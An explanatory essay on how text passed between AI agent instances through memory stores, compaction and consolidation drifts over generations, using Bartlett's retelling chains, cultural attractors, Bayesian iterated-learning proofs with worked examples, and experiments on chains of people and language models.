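# Drift and attractors when AI instances inherit each other's written memory

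## How AI instances inherit written memory

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally freeze the weights after training, so conversations don't change them. AI agents are language models that work through a task in a loop, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. An agent with frozen weights can still behave differently over time if each run reads text that earlier runs left behind and leaves text for later ones. That text may change in style, lose or gain facts, or take on attitudes that nobody deliberately added. *Drift* is cumulative change of this kind that nobody decided on, whatever its cause. Psychologists have studied something similar in people since the 1910s by having them pass stories from one person to the next.

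### Why a model forgets between runs

An *instance* is one run of a model. The model generates text from its weights and its context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and the output of its tools. If an instance learns that a customer wants dates in a certain format, that information exists only in its context and is lost when the run ends. The next instance starts from the same weights and knows nothing of the earlier run except what it is given to read. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a hosted service for running agents called Managed Agents, which works this way by default. According to its documentation, *Using agent memory*, every session starts with a fresh context, and any state the agent built up is lost when the session ends.

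One could keep the *raw record*, the unedited log of what each instance saw and did, and paste all of it into the next instance's context. But contexts have a maximum length, and quality drops well before they are full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the term "context rot" for the way a model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens (word fragments) in its context grows. This happens partly because the architecture relates every token to every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs, and partly because the training data contains fewer long texts than short ones.

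The memory passed from one instance to the next is usually far shorter than the record, and in most cases the instance itself chooses what goes in. The choice is awkward because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out, Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

### The loop of reading and writing

A *memory store* is text that outlasts a run and that later instances read and may add to or change. A *note* is any single piece of text that one instance leaves for later ones. In Managed Agents a store is a collection of up to 2,000 text files, each of at most 100 kB, or roughly 25,000 tokens. One turn of the loop, a *generation*, goes like this:

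1. The platform attaches the store to a new session as an ordinary folder and adds a short description of it to the instance's standing instructions. The instance opens the files it wants with the tools it uses for any other file.
2. The instance does its job, with the notes it has read sitting in its context next to the task.
3. During the work or at the end of it, the instance creates new files or edits old ones. Developers can make a store read-only, but by default instances may write to it.
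4. The platform saves the changes, and the next instance to use the store reads the new text.

Each change also saves a permanent version in the store's history, with the name of the session that made it. This history is useful to a person who looks for it, but the next instance ordinarily reads the current file. Unless the writer recorded it, that instance can't tell from the file what an earlier instance observed, what it guessed, and what it took from an even earlier note.

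Models differ a good deal in what they choose to write down. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Anthropic's November article, describes an Anthropic test in which the agent played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately, produced 413 files in 10,000 steps and won one badge. The much newer Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans, strategies and game rules it had verified, and won four badges. The newer model is also better at most things, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the notes.

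Companies adopt memory because it seems useful. The Japanese firm Rakuten reported 97% fewer first-pass errors from agents with memory, according to Anthropic's product announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. The announcement doesn't explain how Rakuten, a customer, measured this.

### The forms in use in 2026

The simplest form of inherited memory is a note file that every instance reads at the start. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads any file named CLAUDE.md into the context before work begins. Every instance therefore reads the whole file, including any parts that are irrelevant to its task.

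With some searchable stores, the instance starts with little more than file names and uses search commands to look things up as it needs them. Others select notes in advance by comparing numerical representations of their meaning with the task. Either way, a note has an effect only if a search finds it, so its wording and file name matter as well as its truth.

A skills file holds instructions for one kind of task, such as converting a troublesome file type, and the agent opens it when that task comes up. People write many of these files by hand. According to Anthropic, Netflix's agents now carry human corrections forward through memory instead of relying on people to update prompts and skills by hand. This shifts some of the writing from people to instances.

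Memory can also pass through running summaries, a method Anthropic's engineers call compaction. When a long task nears the context limit, the model summarises the conversation and continues in a new context that starts from the summary. Claude Code keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and adds the five most recently opened files. Although this happens within one task, the model is then in much the same position as a new instance, because it has the summary but not the conversation. A job that runs for days may go through this many times. Anthropic warns that compressing too hard can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later.

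*Consolidation* means rewriting many notes or records into fewer, more general ones. Developers increasingly schedule it as a separate job between working sessions. Anthropic calls its version "dreaming" and launched it for Managed Agents on 6 May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'*, 2026). It is still a research preview. OpenAI also uses the word "dreaming" for the system behind ChatGPT's memory. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, described a new version in June that revises memories over time to keep them relevant, available first to paying users in the United States.

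### What happens in a dream

Instances write notes locally, a bit at a time, and after many sessions a memory store fills with duplicates, contradictions and out-of-date entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process for cleaning up a store, called dreaming. A Claude model reads one existing store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a second, separate store. In the new store, it merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it has found across sessions. A dream takes from minutes to a few hours. It leaves the original store unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

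Developers can steer the process with general instructions, such as to focus on coding style. Instructions about a particular sentence usually have no effect, because the model writes a new text from its sources instead of editing the old one. For the same reason, a dream may reword even entries that nobody has complained about, which can contribute to drift.

Session transcripts are a safeguard because they give the model something to check its notes against. 杨 describes a case from the *Pokémon* tests in which Claude had written down the wrong location for a building. The agent relied on the note and kept falling into the same traps and walking in circles. During a dream, the model compared the note with the original session logs, found the mistake and rewrote the entry, and the agent then got through that part of the game. But a dream is limited to 100 sessions, so in a store built from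 thousands, most entries will go through any one dream without the transcripts they came from. Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value is right when the world has changed, but not when the latest entry is just a worse paraphrase of the earlier one.

According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or have someone review the changes first. With automatic updates, each dream's output becomes the next dream's input, and there is evidence that this kind of repeated rewriting can damage the facts and lessons in a memory store.

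### Chains, shared stores and retraining

A *chain* is a sequence of instances in which each receives what the one before it wrote. If one instance leaves something out, the next can recover it only by guessing or by finding it out again. A long task with repeated compaction is close to a pure chain.

Many deployed stores are more complicated than a chain. Several agents can work on one Managed Agents store at the same time, and a session can use up to eight stores, some private to one user and others shared across a company. An old note may survive for months next to three later paraphrases of it, so a reader can notice any disagreement between them. But a single bad note can also reach hundreds of instances before anyone rewrites it. In a shared store, unlike in a chain, some notes may be read at the expense of others. Regular consolidation makes a shared store more like a chain in which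 the whole store is passed on at each step.

Both differ from training new models on text that older models wrote. Training changes the weights, and therefore everything the model does, including how it reads. A memory store leaves the weights fixed, so if a developer deletes the store, the next instance behaves as the first one did. Fixed weights also give every instance in a chain the same leanings, unless the developer switches models, so each instance reapplies any slight preference for a particular phrasing. Outsiders who plant false memories in a store pose a different problem, one of security.

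An invented example shows how little has to go wrong. Suppose a series of instances looks after the software of an online shop, and each rewrites the note it inherited about a set of tests:

- First instance: "Payment tests timed out twice this afternoon. The server was busy, so that may be the cause. One rerun passed. Haven't looked at the code."
- Second instance: "Payment tests sometimes time out, probably because the server is busy. Rerunning helps."
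- Third instance: "Payment tests time out when the server is busy. Rerun them."
- Fourth instance: "Payment test failures are harmless. Rerun until they pass."

Over three retellings, "may be" became "probably" and then a plain fact. The first retelling left out the admission that nobody had looked at the code, and a single successful rerun became a general rule. Each writer did roughly what a busy colleague would do with a wordy note. But an instance that inherits the last version and then meets a real fault in the payment code has instructions to ignore it, and it can't tell from the note that those instructions are based on two timeouts and one rerun.

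### Bartlett's retelling chains

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this kind of change in experiments that he began before the First World War and published in his book *Remembering* (1932). In his procedure, which he called *serial reproduction*, one person read a text, waited, and wrote it out from memory. A second person then did the same with the first person's version, and so on. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, gives the wait as 15 to 30 minutes and compares the method to the party game Telephone. Bartlett wanted to study "the combination of changes brought about by many different individuals", as he wrote in a chapter reprinted in *Experiments on Remembering* (1995).

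Bartlett's best-known material was "War of the Ghosts", a Native American story in which a young man joins a war party, learns that his companions are ghosts, hears that he has been shot but feels nothing, and dies at sunrise. Bartlett picked it because its events don't connect in ways his Cambridge participants would expect. The text had already been altered before they read it. The anthropologist Franz Boas wrote the story down from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet and smoothed the translation, and Bartlett then cut phrases he seems to have thought unsuitable.

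Wagoner reproduces the story's ending from nine successive retellings. In the original, something black comes out of the dying man's mouth. The first writer changed this to a black thing that rushed out, and by the third version it was a great black thing that flew. The fourth writer made it the man's soul, still black. The fifth dropped the colour, the sixth changed the soul to a spirit, and by the eighth only the stock phrase that his spirit left the world remained. In the ninth, the man dies, with no mention of a spirit. Each step is small, and the change from "came out" to "flew" seems to have made the change to a soul easier.

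Bartlett found similar tendencies with newspaper reports, arguments and pictures. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings. Stories tended to gain a moral and explanatory links between events. Arguments lost their links and shrank to bare statements of conventional opinion, and sometimes a conclusion turned into its opposite. An Egyptian drawing of an owl ended up as a black cat. One omission could also lead to a series of connected changes as people later in the chain filled the gap.

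Bartlett's results need some care because he used almost no statistics and selected which chains to present. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall argue that he and his followers overstated how unreliable memory is. They add that his theory also predicts accurate recall, because people change unfamiliar material to fit what they know, while material that already fits should persist. Bartlett thought that the experimental setting strongly favoured shortening, though it also made people more careful than they are in daily life. The basic effect of passing a text along also appeared in a later experiment with lists of words. *Bartlett revisited* compared the two procedures directly, and recall stayed constant when the same person repeated the list but fell markedly when it went from person to person.

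Unlike Bartlett's participants, an AI instance can read the old note while it writes the new one and can copy it exactly, which should help it. A file also doesn't fade if nobody touches it. Losses therefore come from rewriting, when the instance chooses what to keep and how to rephrase the rest. The instance is worse off in another way, because Bartlett's chains ran through people with different habits, while successive instances are likely to share the same ones.

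### Attractors

People told Little Red Riding Hood aloud for centuries without the changes piling up until the story was unrecognisable. *Cultural Attractors* (2011), by the social and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, explains this without assuming that anybody copied the story faithfully. On this view, retellings vary all the time, but the variations lean in the same directions and largely cancel out. Sperber guesses that someone who had only heard a version that stops when the wolf eats the child would either not pass it on or add a happy ending. He also gives the example of round numbers, which are easier to remember than exact figures.

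Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, quotes Sperber's 1996 definition, under which an attractor exists when the probabilities of transformation are biased towards some point in the space of possible versions, so that versions cluster at and around it. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that someone who receives version *x* passes on version *y*. A version *a* is an attractor if, for many starting versions *x*, the likely *y* are closer to *a* than *x* was.

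Researchers have not used the word "attractor" consistently. Buskell separates four meanings: a patterned way in which individuals change what they receive, a point around which versions cluster, a version that becomes more common, and an equilibrium at which the mix of versions settles. Something can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. For example, a note might become more common in a store only because instances copy it often, without rewriting it. For inherited memory, the most useful definition of an *attractor* is a state towards which content moves from many different starting points, so looking for one means comparing chains that start differently. The content moves across the four notes about payment tests, but a single chain cannot establish an attractor. If other chains began with "probably a bug in the payment library" or "cause unknown" and also ended in a short,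 confident order to rerun the tests, that would be evidence of an attractor.

Sperber insisted that an attractor is a pattern, not a force that produces the pattern. In a memory store, the causes might include an instruction to keep notes brief, a limit on file size, or the model's habits of phrasing. Another possible cause is the reader's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence. Under idealised conditions, a chain of readers and writers provably ends up reflecting that prior, whatever text it started from.

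## Predicting where a chain of readers and writers will settle

The proof comes from research on how languages change. People learn a language from others who once learned it themselves, a process researchers call *iterated learning*. Each learner hears examples, infers the language behind them and produces the examples that the next learner hears. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, showed that for one kind of learner, the starting language has no influence in the long run, and only the learners' prior matters. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, give the example of Quenya, a language J.R.R. Tolkien invented. If an English speaker studies it for a year and then teaches it to another English speaker, who does the same, the speakers eventually teach each other plain English.

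The argument applies equally to things other than language, such as a belief about why a software test fails, provided that each instance learns of the belief only through the previous instance's note.

### Why the chain ends at the prior

Let *h* be a belief, *d* the content of a note and *P*(*h*) the reader's prior for the belief. The *likelihood* *P*(*d* | *h*) is the probability that someone who holds belief *h* writes note *d*. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability of the belief after reading the note:

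*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

Here *P*(*d*) is the probability of the note averaged over all beliefs, weighted by their priors. The reader then samples from the posterior, which means picking one belief at random with its posterior probability, and writes the next note from that belief. For example, a reader who is 70% sure of something adopts it 70% of the time.

Now suppose that the current writer holds each belief *h* with exactly its prior probability. Notes then turn up with probability *P*(*d*), and the next reader adopts belief *h* with probability

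Σ *P*(*h* | *d*) × *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

where both sums run over all possible notes. The first step is Bayes' rule with *P*(*d*) multiplied out. The second works because the probabilities of all the notes that a believer in *h* might write add up to 1. So if the beliefs in a chain ever match the prior, they go on matching it. Mathematicians call a distribution with this property *stationary*.

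That shows that a chain already at the prior stays there. To show that a chain starting elsewhere approaches the prior, Griffiths and Kalish use the fact that each writer's belief depends only on the previous writer's, which makes the sequence a *Markov chain*. A Markov chain with finitely many states approaches one stationary distribution from any start, as long as every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period. Intuitively, the first note's influence fades with each retelling, while the prior influences every reader again.

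The chain's convergence to the prior can also be explained by *Gibbs sampling*, a method statisticians use to draw random values from a complicated distribution over two variables. They start with arbitrary values, then alternate between drawing each variable given the latest value of the other. After enough rounds, the pairs behave like draws from the joint distribution. For a chain of notes, the joint distribution of a note *d* and a belief *h* is *P*(*d*, *h*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*). Reading draws a belief given the note, and writing draws a note given the belief, so the chain carries out Gibbs sampling. Proven results about the method therefore apply to the chain, including that the distance between the distribution of beliefs and the prior shrinks geometrically with the number of generations.

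The condition that every belief can lead to every other matters because a chain can get stuck without it. A belief is a *sink* if readers who adopt it always pass it on, and a chain with several sinks stays in whichever it reaches first. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) describes a near-sink in chains used to draw sentences from BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. At each step, the researchers hid one word and had BERT replace it. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", the phrase was unlikely to change, because any two of its words make the third almost certain. Some chains repeated a single sentence for 5,000 rounds. This stopped when the researchers added a one-in-a-thousand chance per round of starting afresh. Notes that all support each other might persist in a similar way, because an instance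 that doubts one note will find that the others support the note it doubts.

Griffiths and Kalish treat a learner's "prior" as a measure of how much evidence the learner would need before adopting a belief, whatever the reason. The reason could be limited memory or experience with other subjects, as well as an opinion held in advance. An AI instance's prior would depend on its standing instructions and current task as well as its weights, so two teams that use the same model with different instructions may find that their notes settle on different content.

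### A chain with two beliefs

In the example of the online shop whose payment tests time out, suppose the only possible causes are a busy server and a bug in the payment code. Every instance gives the server a prior of 0.8 and the bug 0.2, and no instance investigates the cause. Each note contains one remark about the timeouts, and 70% of the time that remark points to the cause the writer believes in.

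The chain starts with a writer who believes in the bug. With probability 0.3, the note nevertheless points to the server, and its reader then gives the server a probability of

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.903

With probability 0.7, the note points to the bug, and the reader gives the server

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.632

Even after reading a note that points to the bug, an instance is more likely to believe in the server. If the writer believes in the bug, the probability that the next instance believes in the server is 0.3 × 0.903 + 0.7 × 0.632 = 0.713. The corresponding probability for a writer who believes in the server is 0.822. Starting from a writer who believes in the bug, the probability is 0.713 × 0.822 + 0.287 × 0.713 = 0.791 after two generations and 0.799 after three. With each generation, the gap between this probability and 0.8 shrinks to about 11%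 of its previous size.

Even if the first writer found a real bug, one retelling undoes most of the effect of that discovery. A single chain then keeps switching between blaming the bug and blaming the server. The proportion of instances that blame the bug settles at one in five, whether measured across many chains at any later time or over a long stretch of one chain.

With two states, the long-run shares can be calculated without Bayes' rule. Let *a* be the chance that a believer in the bug is followed by a believer in the server, and *b* the chance of the opposite change. The long-run share of believers in the server is *a* / (*a* + *b*), here 0.713 / (0.713 + 0.178) = 0.8. This share depends only on the ratio of the two chances. Suppose 5% of cautious notes become confident at each rewriting, while 1% of confident notes become cautious. Someone who compared a few notes before and after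 a rewriting would see little wrong, yet in the long run five out of six notes would be confident. The share of confident notes would move halfway from its starting value to that level in about 11 generations.

### When readers always pick the most probable belief

Each instance might adopt the belief with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling one. In the example, that belief is the server after either kind of note, with a probability of 0.903 or 0.632. Every instance from the second onwards therefore believes in the server, and the long-run probability of that belief is 1.0, compared with a prior of 0.8. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths studied this kind of amplification in 2007.

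The strength of the original bias may hardly matter. Griffiths and Kalish have a formula for chains in which some notes fit two competing beliefs equally well, so readers fall back on the one they already favour. If half of the notes are like this and the rest point the wrong way 5% of the time, the favoured belief has a long-run probability of 0.955 for any prior probability between 0.5 and 0.95. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* applies this to linguistics, where a feature that nearly all languages share may come from a weak bias in the human mind rather than a strong constraint. Similarly, if every note in a store has ended up with the same cautious tone, the model may have only a weak preference for that tone.

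Amplification isn't guaranteed either. If the prior in the payment example is changed to 0.6 against 0.4, a single remark is enough to outweigh it. Each instance then believes whichever cause the last note points to, so the chain spends equal time on the two causes despite the bias in the prior.

### Richer notes slow the change

A note with more evidence makes the next reader more likely to agree with the writer. Griffiths and Kalish simulated chains with 260 possible languages and between 1 and 10 examples per generation. With learners who sampled, the number of examples didn't affect how often each language appeared in the end, but it did affect how long each one lasted. With ten examples, the same language often survived for several generations.

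The table shows this for the payment tests, with the original prior of 0.8. Each row gives the probability that an instance blames the server when the first instance in the chain blamed the bug.

| Remarks per note | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Long run, readers who sample | Long run, readers who pick the most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
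| 5 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

With twenty remarks per note, a chain of sampling readers needs 39 generations to get as close to the prior as it gets in two generations with one remark per note. If instances rewrite a store's notes only a few times a year, the starting belief may be effectively permanent, but an agent that compresses its own context dozens of times during a long task can drift that far before the task ends. The last column shows that when readers pick the most probable belief instead of sampling, adding remarks to each note changes where the chain settles as well as how quickly it settles.

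Xu and Griffiths extended the analysis in 2010 to quantities on a continuous scale, such as a length or a duration. Suppose readers expect a test run to last *m* minutes, and their uncertainty about this has variance *s*². A note conveys the writer's figure *x* with some blur of variance *t*², perhaps because the writer put "quite slow" where a number should have been. The reader's best estimate is a weighted average of the note and the expectation:

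estimate = *m* + *k* × (*x* − *m*), where *k* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

Since *k* is below 1, the average distance from the expected value shrinks each generation, with a fraction *k*ⁿ left after *n* generations. Say readers expect 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4, and notes add a blur with a standard deviation of 2. Then *k* is 16/20, or 0.8. If the first instance measured 30 minutes, later ones will estimate 26 minutes on average, then 22.8, and 12.1 after ten generations. Individual notes still scatter around these averages. If every writer copies the exact figure, *t* is zero and *k* is 1, so the figure doesn't change.

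### Chains of people

Bartlett's chains can't properly test this theory, because nobody knew in advance what his participants' priors about ghosts and war parties were. Griffiths, Kalish and a third psychologist chose a task for which earlier experiments had revealed the prior. When people learn how one quantity depends on another, a rising straight line is the easiest relationship for them to learn.

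In the experiment, 288 students looked at a horizontal bar and set the height of a vertical bar to match it. During 50 training trials, the screen showed them the correct height. They then set 50 more heights without feedback, and the next student trained on those answers. The students formed 32 chains of nine. In a quarter of the chains the first student learned a rising line, and in the others a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

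By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had reached a rising line, usually within a few generations. Three had settled on a falling line, and one showed no clear pattern. The exceptions fit a prior that puts most of its weight on rising lines and a little on falling ones. Nine generations are too few to measure the exact long-run proportions, so the experiment is much better evidence that chains move toward the prior than that they converge to it exactly.

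### Chains of language models

Whether the theory applies to language models depends on whether reading a prompt resembles applying Bayes' rule. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) assumed that it does and used chains to estimate GPT-4's priors, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 1, so that the model sampled from its unadjusted probabilities.

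In one task, GPT-4 read how many of 10 coin flips had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in the next 100. If it answered 80, a program flipped a simulated coin with an 80% chance of heads 10 times and showed GPT-4 the result as if the task were new. The chains started from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. After 12 steps, most answers were close to 0 or 100. Experiments with people had produced a similar U-shaped distribution, and Zhu and Griffiths interpreted it as GPT-4's prior about proportions.

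In another task, GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein and the background each affected a gene. It first read how many DNA fragments out of 16 had the gene active without the protein, and how many out of 16 had it active with the protein. The estimates stopped changing noticeably after seven generations when the protein could activate the gene, and after eight when it could suppress it. The resulting distributions looked much like those from people.

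Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether the priors from their chains could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about proteins and genes. For activating proteins, predictions from the chain's prior correlated with the answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For suppressing proteins the gap was wider, 0.79 against 0.72, although the flat prior's typical error was slightly smaller. The chains therefore revealed something about GPT-4's expectations, but using it improved the predictions only a little. Their set-up also differs from a memory store because GPT-4 only read the data and a program generated each new set, so GPT-4's writing habits did not affect the result.

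Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, raised a more basic objection. It would be odd for a model to have a prior that nearly all coins always land on the same side. They pointed out that a U shape also appears if the model simply repeats the proportion it saw, with no prior and no sampling. Shown 7 heads in 10 flips, such a model always predicts 70 in 100. The program's next 10 flips might give 8 heads, and the 10 after that might give 9. Once a set of flips comes up all heads or all tails, every later prediction stays at 100 or 0. Biologists call this process the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift.

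The two explanations differ in how the starting point affects the result. In the copying process, the average number of heads doesn't change from one generation to the next. A chain that starts from 7 heads in 10 therefore has a 70% chance of ending at all heads and a 30% chance of ending at all tails. If a model samples from a posterior, the starting point shouldn't matter. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at an average of 50% heads, so copying would also have produced a roughly symmetrical U.

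Cui and Yu ran the coin task on six models from every starting count between 0 and 10 heads. GPT-4o mini behaved like a copier, and its results closely followed the predicted line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each ended with the same distribution whatever the start. This distribution was centred on a fair coin for the two Claude models and leaned towards tails for Llama. GPT-4o almost always ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave zero heads but not all heads. The small model Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern.

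Cui and Yu propose testing whether a chain samples from a prior by varying its starting point and comparing the endings. Different endings rule this out, but matching endings can't confirm it. GPT-4o's chains all reached the same attractor, all heads, because of one small quirk in how the model answers. Few people would conclude from this that the model expects every coin to always land heads. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so it is still unclear what its U shape means.

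Results on a second task fit the theory better. The models read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live, and the next prompt used a random age below that prediction. A model that picked the lifespan under which the stated age was most likely would answer with that same age. None of the six models did, and all of them converged on similar distributions from different starts. The same model seems able to act like a sampler on one question and a copier on another. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may split differently between sampling and copying.

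Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the theory on longer texts. They trained a model on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 new ones, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and repeated this for ten generations. Since each copy was fresh, only the text carried anything over, as in a memory store. They measured how closely similarity in sentence structure tracked similarity in meaning. In chains that started from ordinary text, this measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In chains that started from artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33.

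The chains from the two starting points ended close together, as the theory predicts. But the measure reversed direction after three generations, so the first few steps of a chain can be a poor guide to where it will end. The decline also depended on which passages Guo and colleagues kept between generations. The measure held up when they kept only the 70% that scored best on tests of comprehension, but not when they kept a random 70%.

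One can't tell in advance how a model will treat a given kind of note, so measuring its rewriting is safer than guessing its prior. Griffiths and Kalish's general method works for any fixed way of reading and writing. One sorts the possible notes into a manageable number of types, has the model rewrite many notes of each type once, and records how often each type turns into each other type. These frequencies form a matrix, and its stationary distribution is the predicted long-run mix of types. The prediction fails if the types are too coarse, because two notes of the same type may then have different chances of turning into other types.

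### What a real store changes

In Griffiths and Kalish's proof, every learner has the same prior, sees only what the previous learner produced, and knows how likely a writer with each belief is to produce each note. A working memory store can violate all of these assumptions, and some of the violations help preserve what earlier instances learned.

Earlier evidence often survives. If every instance can read the same raw record as well as the latest note, the proof still works, but the posterior given that record replaces the prior. Suppose the first instance in the payment example kept five raw observations that all pointed to the bug, each with the usual 70% reliability. An instance that reads them gives the server a probability of 0.05, so the chain will settle there instead of at 0.8. Five unedited log lines therefore affect where the chain settles more than any number of remarks that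 each instance rephrases. This is only true if instances read the record, and many won't if there is a short summary next to it.

Readers may also overestimate how reliable the notes are. If they believe that remarks point to the right cause 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, the chain in the example settles at 0.69. That is closer to an even split than the prior is, because readers who trust the last note too much are swayed by its chance errors.

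Griffiths and Kalish show that in a very large population, where each learner learns from one random member, the share of learners with each belief also converges to that belief's prior probability. So even with many notes and many readers, the readers' shared expectations still determine how common each belief becomes, provided that nobody's notes are more likely to be read than anyone else's.

The theory is less useful when different models share a store or a developer switches to a new model. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports simulations by Navarro and colleagues in which learners with different biases shared a chain, and those with stronger biases had more influence, though indirectly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* describes learning in groups with mixed biases as an open question. In the simplest case, a complete switch from one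 model to another, old notes without supporting evidence should start moving towards the new model's prior at once.

### When knowledge accumulates

Instances usually get new evidence as well as inherited notes. One that works on the payment code sees timeouts for itself, so a long chain might eventually find the true cause. *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu and Griffiths, 2009) uses mathematics and experiments with people to study when knowledge builds up along a chain of learners. The study varied whether learners received data from the world and what they received from the previous learner. Knowledge built up when learners could tell each other how plausible the different hypotheses were, but not when they could only see what earlier learners did.

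In the payment example, suppose the cause really is a bug, and each instance sees one timeout of its own, which points to the true cause 70% of the time. If an instance adds this to the single remark it inherited, picks a belief and writes one new remark, the chain settles at a probability of 0.72 for the server. Even after a thousand generations, each with its own evidence, the latest instance is still more likely than not to be wrong. If each instance instead writes down its odds, such as "I'd say four to one for the server", the next instance starts from those odds and updates them with its own observation. The server's average probability is then 0.44 after five generations and 0.09 after twenty, and it keeps falling towards zero.

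The numbers improve because the odds reflect everything earlier instances saw, while a bare conclusion records only the last choice. In the first of the four invented notes about payment tests, the expressions of doubt served the same purpose as the odds. An instance that passes on odds also has to say which observations they include, or a later reader of the same log will count the evidence twice.

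Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objected to the stronger claim that accumulation requires people to communicate their beliefs about hypotheses. Bryson argued that this requirement would make it impossible to explain how humans gained the ability to communicate such beliefs, but accepted that communicating them speeds up accumulation. The second point is the useful one for AI agents, since they can already write down how sure they are and why.

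Chazelle and Wang looked at the problem from the other side and asked what it takes to keep one particular belief alive indefinitely when no new evidence comes in. With notes of constant length, it can't be done. Each generation has some small chance of losing the belief, and over an endless chain these chances add up to near-certainty. But the chance of a loss falls exponentially as notes get longer. If notes grow a little in each generation, the chances form a series with a finite sum, and one can make that sum as small as one likes. The number of observations that Chazelle and Wang show to be sufficient in generation *t* is

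(4 / *D*²) × ln(*n* × *t* / (*e* × *p*))

where *n* is the number of possible beliefs, *p* is the prior of the one to preserve, *e* is the acceptable probability that a given instance will have lost it, and *D* measures how different a typical observation looks under that belief and its closest rival.

For the bug in the payment example, with a prior of 0.2 and an acceptable risk of 5%, *D*² is 0.16. The formula then gives about 130 observations in the first note, 190 in the tenth, 250 in the hundredth and 305 in the thousandth. The first note has to be long because single observations are weak evidence, but after that every tenfold increase in the chain's length adds only about 58 observations to the number needed in the last note. These numbers are enough to guarantee the result, though smaller ones may also work. A memory store with a fixed size limit can't hold notes that grow forever,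 but a chain of a few hundred generations would not need unlimited growth.

For quantities on a continuous scale, the requirement is stricter, because another possible value is always very close to the true one. The number of observations required by Chazelle and Wang's proof then grows roughly in proportion to the number of generations. They found that the growth returns to roughly logarithmic if each learner chooses a teacher at random from the chain instead of always learning from the latest one. Instances can do something similar if their store keeps old notes and they sometimes read one from an early generation, not just the newest summary.

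## Separating random loss, systematic pull and selection in a shared store

In the simplest chain, each instance inherits a single note. A shared store holds many notes, so we can measure what share of them contain a given claim, as well as how the claim changes. That share can change for three reasons. *Random loss* is the part of drift caused by chance in what instances keep, and it has no preferred direction. *Systematic pull* comes from rewriting that shifts notes in the same direction each time, for example towards the model's prior. *Selection* occurs when instances are more likely to keep, read or copy some notes than others.

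Suppose that after a year, every note in the memory store shared by an online shop's AI instances says to rerun failed payment tests. Random loss, systematic pull or selection could have produced this, and a single store isn't enough to tell which. Repeated runs from the same starting notes provide more evidence. With random loss alone, the advice fills some stores and disappears from others. Pull makes the stores more alike, even if they start with different notes, and it can create advice that none of them contained at the start. Selection spreads the existing notes that instances find and copy most often, so the result depends on the starting notes and on the rule for keeping or finding notes.

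### Random loss

The Wright–Fisher model of chance copying, which matched GPT-4o mini's coin predictions, also describes an idealised store. Say the store holds *N* notes, and a share *p* of them contain a certain claim. At each rewrite, a program fills a new store by picking an old note at random and copying it, *N* times over. It may pick the same note several times and miss others altogether. The number of new notes with the claim then varies like the number of heads in *N* flips of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The expected share is still *p*, and its variance is

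*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

With 20 notes, two of which contain the claim, the standard deviation of the claim's share after one rewrite is 6.7 percentage points. The program also has a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of missing both notes. Copying can't bring back a lost claim or remove one that has spread to every note, so every run eventually ends with the claim in all of the notes or none of them.

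As in the coin task, a claim's expected share never changes, so its probability of taking over equals its starting share, whether or not it is true or useful. The claim in the example vanishes in 90% of runs, after about ten rewrites on average. In the other 10%, it takes over after about 38.

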